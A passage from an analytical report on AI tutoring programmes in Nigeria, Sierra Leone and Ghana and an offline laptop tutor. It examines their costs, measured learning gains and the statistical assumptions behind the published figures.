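| Data and teaching support | 2,400 | 3.65 | 9,600 | 14.61 |
| Use of equipment | 2,321 | 3.53 | 9,286 | 14.13 |
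| Teachers' stipends and transport | 1,964 | 2.99 | 7,857 | 11.96 |
| Management | 1,000 | 1.52 | 1,000 | 1.52 |
| Total | 31,669 | 48 | 81,442 | 124 |

Content development, which covers the lesson guides and prompts, makes up 72 per cent of the fixed costs in the pilot and 88 per cent over four quarters. It is also the easiest cost to spread over more pupils, since the $27,900 spent on it comes to $42 per pupil for 657 pupils but less than $3 for 10,000. Repeating the six weeks with the same materials would cost about $33 per pupil.

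The team puts the marginal cost at $9 but does not show the calculation. Benefits for pupils, presumably the snacks and meals, already come to $7.37, so $9 is plausible for adding one more pupil to a lab with an empty seat. It is too low for a new school, which also needs trained teachers, data and equipment, so the average variable cost of $27 is a better guide for that case.

The $124 appears to cover about 24 weeks of sessions, not a full school year of 36, because most of the running costs are exactly four times the six-week amounts. It is still almost ten times the $13 a year in the earlier example of a tutor for a million pupils. Content, meals and stipends make up about $80 of the $124, and a ministry could avoid most of that by using the tutor in ordinary lessons and sharing the content among many schools.

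Copilot does not appear in the table. The team chose it because it was the only free way to use GPT-4 at the time, so Microsoft paid for the computing. At the prices used earlier, twelve sessions would have cost $0.55 per pupil with Flash-Lite and $6.65 with Carbon, before any discount for caching, if each pair of pupils had exchanged 40 messages and replies in every session. A larger risk than these costs is that Microsoft could withdraw the free tool, as OpenAI briefly did with GPT-4o.

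More importantly, the budget excludes electricity and school buildings, and counts only the wear on the computers during the pilot. A ministry without donated machines would have to pay the full purchase price at the start. It would also need backup power, which the researchers call crucial. San Martin and Sajid did not check the cost table.

### How $100 buys 3.2 years

To convert the gain into equivalent years of schooling, De Simone and colleagues follow Evans and Yuan (2019), in *Equivalent Years of Schooling*, who compared the reading scores of adults with different amounts of schooling in Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam. One of their estimates is that 1 SD of reading ability corresponds to 6.5 years at school. The calculation is then short:

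0.238 SD × 6.5 years per SD = 1.55 years

1.55 years ÷ $48 × $100 = 3.2 years

The conversion assumes that Nigerian pupils learn at the same pace as people in those five countries did. Evans and Yuan's estimates range from 4.7 to 6.8 years per SD, depending on the method. The lowest estimate would give 2.3 years per $100.

It also treats 1 SD on the Nigerian test as equal to 1 SD among adults, but adults who left school at different ages probably differ more in reading than 15-year-olds in the same grade do. If so, the true gain is smaller than 1.5 years. Finally, it assumes constant returns, so that spending $100 on a pupil would produce about twice as much learning as spending $48.

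Even the published figure is modest compared with those of some other programmes. The median African programme in Evans and Yuan's comparison yields 21.3 years per $100. It paid Kenyan teachers for better test scores and cost only $4.20 per pupil. But Evans and Yuan included only programmes with a clear effect, which raises the median.

Another measure, the learning-adjusted year of schooling, counts years at the standard of a high-performing school system. De Simone and colleagues estimate 0.6 of these years per $100 if the gain lasts one year, and 1.9 if it lasts for pupils' three remaining years at school. In *How to improve education outcomes most efficiently?*, Angrist, Evans and colleagues (2020) found that some of the best programmes deliver about three per $100. On this evidence, the Nigerian programme is good value but not exceptional.

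### How $48 becomes a lifetime of higher pay

The benefit-cost ratio divides the extra income pupils might earn by the cost of the programme.

| Step | Calculation | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | 0.238 SD × 59% per SD | 14% | Better English raises pay in Nigeria as much as reading skill is linked to pay in Kenya |
| Extra income a year | 14% × $6,020 × 0.465 or 0.748 | $392 or $630 | Workers receive 46.5 or 74.8 per cent of national income |
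| Value today | 40 years' income from age 20, discounted at 3% a year | $7,767 or $12,517 | The gain never fades, and every pupil works for 40 years |
| Ratio | Divide by $48 | 161 or 260 | Costs and benefits are in the same kind of dollar |

The assumption in the last row is false. The $6,020 is Nigeria's income per head at purchasing power parity, which raises incomes in poor countries to reflect their lower prices. But the programme's costs were converted at the market rate of 1,400 naira to the dollar. If income at the market rate were a quarter of the adjusted figure, the ratio would fall to between 40 and 65.

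The 59 per cent estimate also depends heavily on the tiny wage that Evans and Yuan assigned to unemployed people. They used the logarithm of wages, and because zero has no logarithm, they entered unemployed people's earnings as $0.00001 a week. On a logarithmic scale, that is so far below a normal wage that small differences in employment have a large effect. If people with better reading scores are just one percentage point more likely to have a job paying $100 a week, this alone adds about 16 points to the estimated return.

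Evans and Yuan call the idea that learning gains last for life "a strong assumption" and present their figures as illustrations, not predictions. They note that the effects of school programmes lasted in some studies but shrank or disappeared in others. If only a tenth of the gain in Benin City survived, the corrected ratio would be between 4 and 6.5. The benefits would still be several times the cost, but a finance minister should not plan on a return of 161.

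De Simone and colleagues advise using such figures to rank programmes, not as exact amounts. But even a ranking is unreliable if one programme's costs are in market dollars and another's are in adjusted dollars.

### From six weeks to a school year

The researchers estimate that each day of attendance added about 0.031 standard deviations (SD) to the overall score. A 36-week school year has 72 sessions, so full attendance would add 2.23 SD. They predict a gain of 1.55 SD at 72 per cent attendance and 1.2 SD at 50 per cent.

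They defend the straight line on the grounds that gains showed no sign of levelling off within the six weeks. Pupils appeared to gain little in the first four or five sessions, while learning to use the computers, so later sessions may have been worth more than the average. But no pupil attended more than twelve sessions, so the data cannot show what happens between the thirteenth and the seventy-second. By Evans and Yuan's conversion, 2.23 SD is more than 14 years of schooling, which is not believable for one year of after-school practice.

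Pupils in longer trials have gained much more slowly. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India whose adaptive software raised Hindi scores by 0.23 SD in four and a half months. The Benin City programme produced about the same gain in English in a third of that time. *One Click Away* (2026) reports that access to an AI mathematics tutor during existing lessons in Tennessee added 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. American pupils start from a higher level and the tutor did not add any lesson time, so the Nigerian programme could well do better than that, but it is very unlikely to do 20 times better.

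It is also unclear whether the original gains lasted through the school holidays, which the team lists as an open question. VoxDev's *How AI tutors improved learning in Nigeria* (2026) covers the same trial, and the researchers presented *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* at a conference in March 2026 with the same six-week results. Evidence on retention is often missing in this field. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) find in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that tutors built on language models can improve learning, but that there is little evidence on whether pupils remember it later. Retesting the 1,328 pupils in the lottery would have been a cheap way to add evidence, though most of them will have left school by now.

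### Pupils who could not take part

All nine schools were in one city and had a room that could serve as a computer lab, which the researchers say is uncommon. They acknowledge that the schools are probably not representative and recommend a trial in rural areas. A rural school would need computers, an internet connection and a reliable power supply before the first session, and the $48 covers little of that.

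Nearly half the pupils at the nine schools did not sign up, and the researchers know little about them apart from their marks. Those marks were slightly lower than the volunteers' in the first term and higher in the second, so the programme did not simply attract the best pupils. Pupils who lived far away may have found it hard to stay after school, and floods kept some from getting there. Holding the sessions during the school day would help these pupils, but the chatbot would then replace other lessons instead of adding 13 hours of English, and the gain might be smaller.

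## Sierra Leone: a chatbot for teachers and a tutor in mathematics lessons

The Nigerian pupils needed a computer lab, donated machines and a new internet connection to use Copilot. Few schools in Sierra Leone could host such a programme. Six per cent of schools there have electricity and 1 per cent have internet, according to EducAid, a charity that has worked in the country for more than 30 years. Its figures appear in an article for GPE KIX, a research programme on education in poorer countries. Researchers have still tried generative AI in Sierra Leone, with teachers using a chatbot on their phones and pupils using Google's Gemini on shared devices in mathematics lessons.

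### A chatbot on WhatsApp

Teachers send questions to TheTeacher.AI through WhatsApp. Software forwards each question, along with standing instructions, to an OpenAI model, and the answer arrives as a text message. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 40,350 queries that 529 teachers sent over 17 months, or about 76 each.

*Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023), an earlier paper on the project, explains that the team chose WhatsApp because it works better than a website on a weak network, uses less data and was already familiar to many teachers. The team offered the chatbot to teachers rather than pupils because many pupils have no device and because it was cautious about giving children a new technology. Teachers used the chatbot free of charge. A ChatGPT Plus subscription would have cost $20 a month, equivalent to 52 per cent of Sierra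 Leone's monthly GDP per head.

About 69 per cent of conversations were requests for facts or explanations, and 11 per cent were about lesson plans and assessment. One teacher asked for the history of basketball, and another asked how to teach fractions to 11-year-olds. Each month, more of the teachers relied on the chatbot than on web search for help with teaching. Use declined slightly over time within each group of new users but rose before the school year began in September.

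### Why a short reply costs less than a web page

To compare the chatbot with search, the researchers sent a sample of the teachers' questions to Google's Sierra Leonean site. They used an internet address in Freetown and a browser set up to behave like a phone common in the region. The average AI answer used 0.80 kilobytes (KB) of data, while the average web page used 2,499 KB, about 3,100 times as much.

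Length explains only a little of this. The average page had 3,311 words, about 21 times as many as the average answer, which had 156. Most of the remaining data consists of images, fonts, layout instructions, advertisements and program code, which the phone has to download with the text. WhatsApp is already on the phone, so the phone downloads little more than the words of the answer. For the question about basketball, the chatbot's reply used 1.8 KB of data and one of the search results used 9.4 MB.

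Mobile data in Sierra Leone cost $1.01 per gigabyte, so loading a thousand web pages cost $2.41. The data for a thousand AI answers cost less than a tenth of a cent, but computing brought the total to $30.70 at 2022 prices, nearly 13 times the cost of the web pages. By 2024, with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, the total was $0.30, an eighth of the cost of the web pages. Björkegren and colleagues revised the paper in December 2025 and now put the saving over web pages at 98 per cent, which implies about 5 cents per thousand answers.

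The saving depends on the model. The 2024 cost implies about 1,380 input tokens and 155 output tokens per question. Nearly all the input consisted of standing instructions, which the software sent twice to make them harder to override. At the Google prices used earlier, the same thousand answers would cost about $0.80 with Flash-Lite and $8.60 with Carbon, without caching. A frontier model would therefore cost more than three times as much as the web pages. Long conversations cost more, but even with the longest history the chatbot allowed, a thousand answers from GPT-4o mini cost $0.63.

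The researchers probably underestimated the cost of search. They did not count the data for the list of results, and 16 pages they loaded by hand used five times as much data as the automated method had recorded. But a few very large pages raise the average, and a thousand pages of median size cost $1.81.

Much of the advantage comes from sending plain text, which does not require AI. The text of an average web page would take up about 17 KB, and a thousand such pages would cost less than 2 cents to send. A service that sent only this text would therefore be cheaper than the chatbot, but a teacher would still have to find the answer among 3,311 words on a small screen.

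Teachers pay for the data they use when they search the web, whereas the chatbot's operator pays nearly the whole cost of an answer. At the 2024 price, all 40,350 queries would have cost the operator about $12, plus the cost of staff and teacher training. A ministry could easily afford that, and teachers would no longer have to spend their own money on data to prepare a lesson.

### How teachers rated the answers

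The researchers recruited 25 teachers from around the world through an online survey platform. Each teacher rated responses to ten questions, drawn from a sample of 100, without knowing whether a response came from the chatbot or a web page. On five-point scales, they rated the chatbot's answers higher than the web pages by 1.23 points for relevance, 1.12 for helpfulness and 0.6 for correct information. They reported inaccuracies in 10 per cent of the chatbot's answers and 31 per cent of the web pages.

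The comparison was somewhat unfair to search, because each rater saw one page chosen at random from the top five results, while someone searching the web can compare several. For 74 per cent of queries, at least one of the top five pages contained most of the main ideas in the AI answer. The information was usually on the web, but finding it took more data and more reading. Only 2 per cent of the pages came from Sierra Leonean sites. Most of those belonged to the education ministry, which publishes its lesson plans as long documents formatted for printing.

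The raters were also unlikely to know Sierra Leonean classrooms, so they could judge whether an explanation of fractions was correct but not whether it would work with 54 children and no textbooks. They may have missed some errors too. The researchers found at least three false statements in the 100 AI answers, including a claim that English has no two-letter words, in an answer that then listed some two-letter words. Those answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini later answered all three questions correctly.

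In a survey of about 150 of the Sierra Leonean users, 72 per cent said they sometimes chose the chatbot over search because they found it more trustworthy. Their trust is reasonable given the ratings, but a single, confidently worded answer leaves a teacher with nothing to compare it with, and checking it on the web uses up the mobile data saved by using the chatbot.

Teachers need a phone that can run WhatsApp to use the chatbot, and good written English helps. Björkegren and colleagues found signs that better-educated teachers used it more, and some teachers in the pilots struggled to write questions it could answer. AfriGPT, a simpler chatbot run by the mobile operator Africell, does not require a smartphone because it works by SMS on a 2G signal, without mobile data. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute report that it has more than 6,000 interactions a day in Sierra Leone.

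The WhatsApp study shows that a chatbot can deliver information cheaply, but it did not test whether teachers taught better or pupils learned more. Two authors, Paul Atherton and Oliver Garrod, developed the chatbot at a company in which they own shares, though the Columbia University researchers who did the analysis had no stake in the company. Atherton also worked on the Gemini trial, which did test pupils.

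### Gemini in half the mathematics lessons

The trial ran from 6 October to 5 December 2025 in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. It involved 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over, in 48 classes in grades 7 and 8. Google and Fab AI, the education technology group that evaluated the trial, randomly chose half the classes in each school and grade to use Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons, for a total of 12 hours over eight weeks. The other classes kept their ordinary lessons.

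Pupils used Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that asks questions and gives hints instead of supplying the answer. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs at a tablet or desktop computer, and the class then discussed what it had learned. In each pair, one pupil typed while the other took notes and helped to think through the questions, and they swapped roles in the next lesson. Teachers prepared the opening prompts themselves after one day of training, which teachers of the ordinary classes also attended.

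In Benin City, pupils with a chatbot had about 13 more hours of English than the control group. In Port Loko, Gemini replaced ordinary lessons, so the two groups should have spent about the same time on mathematics. But some classes used Gemini for more than 24 hours, about the total timetabled for mathematics over eight weeks, so they may have had extra time. One teacher of an ordinary class also organised additional lessons to help it keep up.

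As in Nigeria, the trial tested a whole package and had no comparison group working from printed exercises. Besides Gemini, the package included pair work, a planned discussion and the novelty of a tablet. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that teachers' contributions were as essential as the technology.

### A gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation

The intent-to-treat effect was 0.258 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. The data are compatible with almost no benefit or with one of nearly half a standard deviation, and anything in between. The interval is wide because the researchers assigned whole classes, and pupils who share a teacher tend to have similar results.

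The estimate also depends on how the analysis deals with starting scores. By chance, the Gemini classes began 0.17 SD behind the others.

| Comparison | Pupils | Effect in SD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 1,637 | 0.216 | −0.06 to 0.49 |
| Final scores, adjusted for starting scores | 1,423 | 0.258 | 0.03 to 0.49 |
| Change between the two tests | 1,423 | 0.317 | 0.02 to 0.61 |

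The middle row is the main result and the most sensible of the three. It compares pupils who started with similar scores, which corrects for the Gemini classes starting behind and gives a more precise estimate. But the final scores alone do not rule out the possibility that Gemini had no effect.

*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025) reports a calculation, made before the trial, that it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.257 SD. The results were less precise than planned, and the same calculation with the actual uncertainty gives about 0.32 SD. When a trial can reliably detect only large effects, a statistically significant estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. A ministry that repeated the programme would probably see a somewhat smaller gain than the trial found.

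Some contact between the groups may have had the opposite effect. Many teachers taught both kinds of class, and the researchers told them not to use Gemini outside the chosen lessons. But in later focus groups, 13 teachers described preparing lessons with it, one of them "almost every blessed day". If this also improved their teaching in ordinary classes, the measured difference understates Gemini's effect.

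According to attendance records, 69 per cent of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the 12 hours requested. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, contrasts this with the 5 per cent typical of voluntary educational software. The comparison is misleading because these pupils were in scheduled lessons with their teacher, so the 69 per cent mainly reflects that teachers ran the lessons and pupils came to school.

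Google and Fab AI also report a gain of 0.380 SD for pupils who completed the 12 hours. They did not measure this separately. The method, in effect, divides the average gain by the share of pupils who reached 12 hours:

0.258 ÷ 0.69 = 0.37 SD

The small remaining difference comes from statistical adjustments. The calculation attributes the whole gain to pupils who reached the threshold, so it assumes that a pupil with 11 hours gained nothing. That is unlikely, so 0.380 SD is probably too high.

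Ghahramani equates the average gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning, and the gain from the full 12 hours with 1.8 to 2.5 years. These ranges match the conversion rates of 4.7 and 6.5 years per SD discussed for Nigeria. Those rates are based on adults' reading, and applying them to teenagers' mathematics makes the conversion more doubtful still. Ordinary progress in these schools was very slow, with the average score in classes without Gemini rising by only 0.007 SD between the two tests.

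The researchers retested 93 per cent of the Gemini pupils and 91 per cent of the others, far more than in Benin City. In its May 2026 update, the AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public register of economics trials, lists attrition as unrelated to treatment, but the researchers found a small, statistically significant difference in their own analysis. This difference matters little, because even if all the extra Gemini pupils who stayed were top scorers, removing them would lower the effect by only about 0.07 SD. A more serious limit is that data collection ended on 10 December, five days after the last lesson, so nobody knows whether the gain lasted.

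### Stronger pupils gained more

The effect rose by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of a pupil's starting score, with an interval from 0.074 to 0.315. In this analysis, the effect for a pupil with an average starting score was 0.250 SD, slightly below the overall figure. For pupils further from the average:

One SD below: 0.250 − 0.195 = 0.055 SD

One SD above: 0.250 + 0.195 = 0.445 SD

If scores follow a bell curve, the weaker pupil would move from the 16th percentile to about the 17th, and the stronger one from the 84th to about the 93rd. The weaker pupil's gain is too small to distinguish from zero. Compared with ordinary lessons, the programme would widen the gap between the two by 0.39 SD, more than its average gain. On the same straight line, the estimated gain falls to zero for a pupil about 1.3 SD below average, but few pupils score that low and the true pattern may not be straight.

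The results also differed by grade. The effect was 0.35 SD in grade 8 and −0.08 SD in grade 7, where pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than those without. The negative figure may be due to chance, because there were only 16 grade 7 classes and the usual methods understate uncertainty with so few. Both grades sat the same tests, and the younger pupils presumably began with lower scores, so the differences by grade and by starting score may partly overlap. Google and Fab AI give the grade results in an appendix, and Ghahramani does not mention them. A ministry choosing where to start would need to know that all of the average gain came from grade 8.

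Stronger pupils also gained more in Nigeria, but slow typing and unfamiliar computers were a partial explanation there. In Port Loko, 11 teachers said that poor reading and writing got in the way. Some pupils copied questions wrongly from the board, and Gemini's long replies discouraged weak readers. Yet pupils with low scores on an English reading test gained about as much as the others. Pairing may be one reason. Nine teachers described putting a stronger pupil with a weaker one, so a poor reader may have had a partner to read the replies aloud.

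If so, weak mathematics was a bigger obstacle than weak reading. One teacher noted that some pupils did not know their multiplication tables. A tutor that answers with another question is of little use to a pupil who cannot take the next step. Pupils also shared a device in pairs, and the stronger partner may have done most of the thinking. The researchers cannot check this because the transcripts do not show who typed what.

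Google and Fab AI acknowledge that "new tools frequently widen achievement gaps rather than close them", and say they want to achieve the opposite. They suspect that the main barriers are motivation, reading and digital skills, and they propose changes to teaching methods and classroom activities. They do not expect more accurate or more personalised models to solve the problem. Some changes would be easy to test, such as a short check of basic skills before each topic, or having the teacher sit with the weakest pupils while the others use Gemini. Two teachers asked for spoken replies, which would help pupils who read poorly but require headphones in a full classroom.

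### Devices, power and a monitor in every school

EducAid placed a field monitor in each of the 12 schools for the whole trial. The monitors charged the devices, prepared them before lessons and dealt with technical faults. They usually waited outside the classroom so as not to affect the teaching. The Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the work. However, Google and Fab AI do not say who bought the tablets and computers, who paid for the internet connection and electricity, or what the trial cost per pupil.

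Even with this help, nine teachers complained about the internet or the power supply. One said the connection normally stayed down until the monitor stepped in. The main difficulty was probably the reliability of the connection rather than the amount of data. A live lesson needs a connection that works for 30 devices at a set time, whereas a teacher using WhatsApp can wait for the signal to return. If the replies were as long as the WhatsApp answers, the text of all 56,672 would come to about 45 megabytes and cost less than 5 cents, though Gemini's replies were probably longer and its app also loads code and images.

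By a rough estimate, the tablets and monitors would each cost more than the AI's replies. The trial's replies would cost about $1.50 per pupil at Carbon's prices, assuming short answers and some reasoning. Monitors would add $5.50 per pupil if each cost $200 a month for two months. If its classes took turns, a school would need about 18 tablets, or about $12 per pupil a year at $150 per tablet spread over three years. Other classes could share the tablets, and one technician might serve several schools. But the programme that produced the gain included a technician, so a ministry that left one out to save money could not assume it would get the same gain.

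Google and Fab AI describe the trial as realistic because teachers received no coaching after their day of training. The teaching was realistic, but having a full-time technician for about 73 pupils is far from normal in a country where so few schools have electricity. The trial also excluded pupils under 13, and some classes with many younger pupils could not take part.

Teachers reported other practical problems. Pairs working on the same topic got different questions from Gemini, which made whole-class discussion difficult. Some pupils found other apps on the tablets, and two teachers worried about theft. One pleasant surprise was that Gemini taught the laws of indices in Krio, the country's common language, when a pupil chose it.

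### A trial by the tool's developer

Google makes Gemini and would benefit from good results. The analysis plan, Fab AI's *Evaluating the impact of Gemini Guided Learning on mathematics achievement*, lists Fab AI as the evaluator and Google DeepMind, Google's research laboratory, as a collaborator. The final report describes Google DeepMind as leading the whole research collaboration, and a Google employee led the writing of the report.

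The partners took several steps to limit bias. They registered the trial before lessons began, which makes it harder to choose a favourable outcome afterwards. Laterite, a research consultancy, led the data collection. Oxford MeasurEd, a separate assessment company, wrote and administered the tests, and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Half the questions covered topics taught during the trial and half covered broader mathematics, so scores did not depend only on practice with the tool.

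These safeguards make the test scores more credible than the evidence about pupils' conversations. Google and Fab AI report that 91 per cent of conversations, weighted by length, were aimed at building understanding or skills and that only 2 per cent of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution, but another Gemini model did the classification. Ghahramani also says that pupils enjoyed mathematics more, but the published evidence for this comes from focus groups with teachers, who hoped to keep the tablets and extend the programme to other classes.

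Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because, according to the registry, neither the data nor the code is available. The Nigerian trial's data, by contrast, are public. With access to the data, other researchers could check, in particular, whether one or two unusual classes produced the grade 7 result. More evidence should come from a series of similar trials in other countries. Valdes Aspillaga (2026) registered one of these, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, with pupils in grades 8 and 9 in India. The researchers there could test whether weaker pupils gain more when teachers prepare them differently.

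## A tutor that runs offline on a cheap laptop

The Gemini lessons in Port Loko depended on an internet connection that sometimes failed. A tutor whose model runs on the learner's own laptop avoids that problem, along with data and token charges. Guo, Tang and colleagues released a free tutor of this kind in September 2026 and describe it in *LLMersion* (2026). It teaches English on a laptop costing about $200, and needs the internet only to download the software and optional new reading material. Nobody has yet tested whether people learn from it.

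### Four skills from one document

LLMersion is for people who can read English but struggle to follow or speak it, often because they learned it from books or in large classes. In a class of 50, an hour divided equally gives each pupil just over a minute to speak.

The learner opens a document, perhaps a textbook chapter, in a browser. The software reads it aloud, highlights the current sentence and shows a Chinese translation underneath. Selecting a word brings up its pronunciation and meaning and adds it to a vocabulary list. The learner can then hold down a key to talk to the tutor about the text. The tutor replies aloud and tries to reuse words from the list, while the software corrects the learner's grammar and checks the pronunciation. The learner can also retell the passage in writing and get a corrected version with short notes.

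Five models share the work:

| Model | Parameters | Memory | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokoro | 82 million | 0.4 GB | Reads text aloud |
| OPUS-MT | 77 million | 0.3 GB | Translates English into Chinese |
| Whisper | 74 to 244 million | 0.3 to 0.9 GB | Writes down what the learner says |
| Phoneme recogniser | 300 million | 1.2 GB | Identifies individual speech sounds |
| Small language model | 1 to 4 billion | 0.8 to 2.5 GB | Converses, corrects and simplifies |

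To check pronunciation, the software compares the sounds in the learner's recording with those in the synthetic voice's version of the same words. In free conversation, it has to infer which words the learner meant. A learner who says "sheep" instead of "ship" gets no correction if Whisper transcribes the word as "sheep". Flashcards avoid this problem because each card specifies the word to say.

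### Fitting a model into a laptop's memory

Developers usually release a model with each parameter stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. Quantization rounds the parameters so that each takes up fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values.

One common method divides the parameters into blocks of 32 and chooses 16 evenly spaced values for each block. If the values are 0.01 apart, a parameter of 0.0337 becomes 0.03. The software stores the number 3 in 4 bits, and stores the spacing of 0.01 once for the whole block. If the spacing takes 16 bits, it adds half a bit per parameter. For a model with 3 billion parameters:

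Before: 3 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 6 GB

After: 3 billion × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.7 GB

Guo and colleagues cite a 2.02 GB file for a model of this size. Such files usually store some sensitive parameters at higher precision, and models described as having 3 billion parameters often have slightly more.

With the 3-billion-parameter model and the larger version of Whisper, the whole system needs about 5 GB of memory. That fits easily on a 16 GB laptop that Guo and colleagues found on sale for $227. On an 8 GB machine, the software has to leave the phoneme recogniser unloaded until it is needed. The recogniser takes up 1.2 GB, exactly what 300 million parameters need at 32 bits each, so quantizing it too would probably save most of that memory.

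Quantization also makes the model faster, because the processor has to read nearly all the parameters from memory to generate each token. If the memory delivers 25 GB a second, an assumed figure for a cheap laptop, a 2 GB model can generate at most about 12 tokens a second and a 6 GB model about 4. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus would need about 4.5 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter, so it would fit on the same laptop but generate at most 5 or 6 tokens a second.

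### Speed and quality

People listen to speech at about 183 words a minute. At 0.75 words per token, the tutor has to generate 4.1 tokens a second to speak at that rate. Guo and colleagues cite hobbyists' measurements of 5 to 15 tokens a second for a 3-billion-parameter model on cheap laptops, and 4 to 9 on an $80 single-board computer.

That is fast enough once the tutor is talking, but the learner may have to wait for it to start. A 40-word reply is about 53 tokens, which takes 4 to 11 seconds on the laptop and up to 13 on the single-board computer. Speaking the first sentence while the model writes the next would shorten the wait, but the estimate leaves out the time the model needs to process the document and the earlier conversation. LLMersion also writes its grammar correction at the same time as its reply, and on a cheap laptop the two tasks would compete for processor and memory.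 Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured the full delay, the power draw or how hot the laptop gets.

They argue that small models are good enough for the tutor's limited tasks. They cite models of about 3 billion parameters that score in the low to mid 60s out of 100 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. These scores are weak evidence of how well a model corrects a beginner's sentence. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits also usually makes it somewhat less accurate. A school could check the tutor's quality with little extra work by giving it a few hundred sentences that pupils wrote and a teacher has already marked.

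LLMersion comes with a 20-item questionnaire that asks learners to rate their own skills after the first session and again after a week, a month and a year. Guo and colleagues have not yet used it. Higher ratings would not show that the software caused the improvement, because people who give up may stop answering and the others may be learning elsewhere. The researchers say a controlled study would be needed to establish that.

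### Three years of costs

Guo and colleagues estimate that an hour of practice a day for five years would cost $245 with a new laptop, including $18 for electricity, compared with $1,200 for a $20-a-month chatbot subscription. Their estimate leaves out repairs and the device that the subscriber needs, and it assumes that a very cheap laptop lasts five years. Most importantly, a tutor billed by the token can cost far less than $20 a month.

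The table compares an hour of practice a day for three years, or 1,095 hours. It assumes repairs cost 10 per cent of the purchase price each year. The laptop draws 60 watts, the higher of the two figures Guo and colleagues use, and electricity costs 16.5 cents per kWh. The cloud learner has a $150 tablet, spends $1 a month on data and asks 20 questions an hour. Token prices are the same as those used for the ministry's budget.

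| Dollars per learner over three years | LLMersion, new laptop | Cloud tutor, Flash-Lite | Cloud tutor, Carbon with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 227 | 150 | 150 |
| Repair | 68 | 45 | 45 |
| Electricity | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Mobile data | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Usage fees | 0 | 25 | 125 |
| Total | 306 | 257 | 357 |

The offline tutor, LLMersion, costs less than the frontier model but more than the cheap cloud model, Flash-Lite, because it needs a better machine. If five learners shared each device and data package, LLMersion and Flash-Lite would cost about the same, at $70 and $72 per learner, because sharing does not reduce usage fees.

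The device a family already owns matters more than any of these differences. With a suitable laptop, LLMersion costs $11 for electricity plus repairs. A family with only a smartphone could not run it, but could use the cheap cloud tutor for about $61. Speech could reverse the cloud tutor's advantage, because using Google's audio model for 20 minutes of each hour would add $810, whereas LLMersion's voice is free.

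### Rori: a cloud tutor on a cheap phone

Rori, the mathematics tutor from Ghana, works on cheap devices because its model runs in the cloud. Pupils use it through WhatsApp, so the "basic" phone it needs is in practice an inexpensive smartphone. Rising Academies, a network of schools in West Africa, wrote more than 500 short lessons for it. Each has an explanation and practice questions, and a pupil who gets stuck receives a hint and then a worked solution. Language models interpret what pupils type and handle more open conversation.

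*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 11 of the network's schools in 2023. Pupils in five schools used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall, and those in the other six did not. Between February and August, the Rori group improved by 5.13 points on a 35-point test and the other group by 2.12 points, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations.

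The abstract describes the result as highly significant, but the analysis treats 477 pupils as if a lottery had assigned each one separately, when it had assigned 11 schools. As in Port Loko, assigning whole groups makes the result less certain. AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024), which registers a later trial, gives a correlation of 0.09 between the scores of pupils at the same school at the start of the first one. With about 43 pupils per school, the usual correction is:

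√(1 + (43 − 1) × 0.09) = 2.2

The uncertainty is thus about 2.2 times as large as reported, and the plausible range runs from roughly zero to 0.7 SD. This correction may be too large, since pupils' gains could vary less between schools than their scores do. But 30 per cent of the Rori group missed the second test, compared with 20 per cent of the other pupils, which adds to the doubt. The Rori group also had an extra hour of mathematics a week, so, as in Nigeria, extra practice may explain part of the gain.

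Later estimates have not settled the question. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha report an effect of 0.26 SD for 1,035 pupils, which is lower but still large. Anthropic's own account of the project, *Rising Academies’ chatbot tutors reach 150,000+ students*, gives 0.3 SD and reports that Rori now uses Claude. According to the registration, staff often visited the schools in the first trial to make sure pupils used Rori as planned. The researchers therefore planned a 2025 pilot in 17 schools, including government ones, to test Rori without such close supervision. The registry lists no results. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a pilot that showed the programme was feasible. It also describes a proposed trial with 45 schools and 8,100 pupils, which should give a much clearer answer.

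Henkel and colleagues put the marginal cost at about $5 per pupil a year, but WhatsApp has since become more expensive. Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) explains that since 1 October 2026 organisations pay for each reply they send, after the first 1,000 a month from each phone number. Ghana is in the same price region as Kenya, where Techpoint Africa's *WhatsApp will charge businesses per message, starting October 1* gives a rate of 0.44 cents. If Rori sends one message a minute for an hour a week over 36 weeks:

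2,160 messages × $0.0044 = $9.50 per pupil a year

That would nearly triple the $5. In Nigeria, at 1.01 cents, the charge would be about $22. For the average answer in the earlier ten-question session, delivering the reply in Ghana now costs almost four times as much as generating it with Flash-Lite. ICTworks' *Meta Wants to Charge for WhatsApp Messages* reports that one messaging platform advises its customers to reduce back-and-forth. A tutor that gives hints instead of answers cannot easily do that, though it could put several practice questions in one message.

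Meta also restricts who may use the platform. According to its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), since January AI providers may offer general-purpose assistants on the platform only where the law requires Meta to allow them. A mathematics tutor is presumably allowed, but a chatbot that answers teachers' questions on any subject might not be.

### Small AI and big AI

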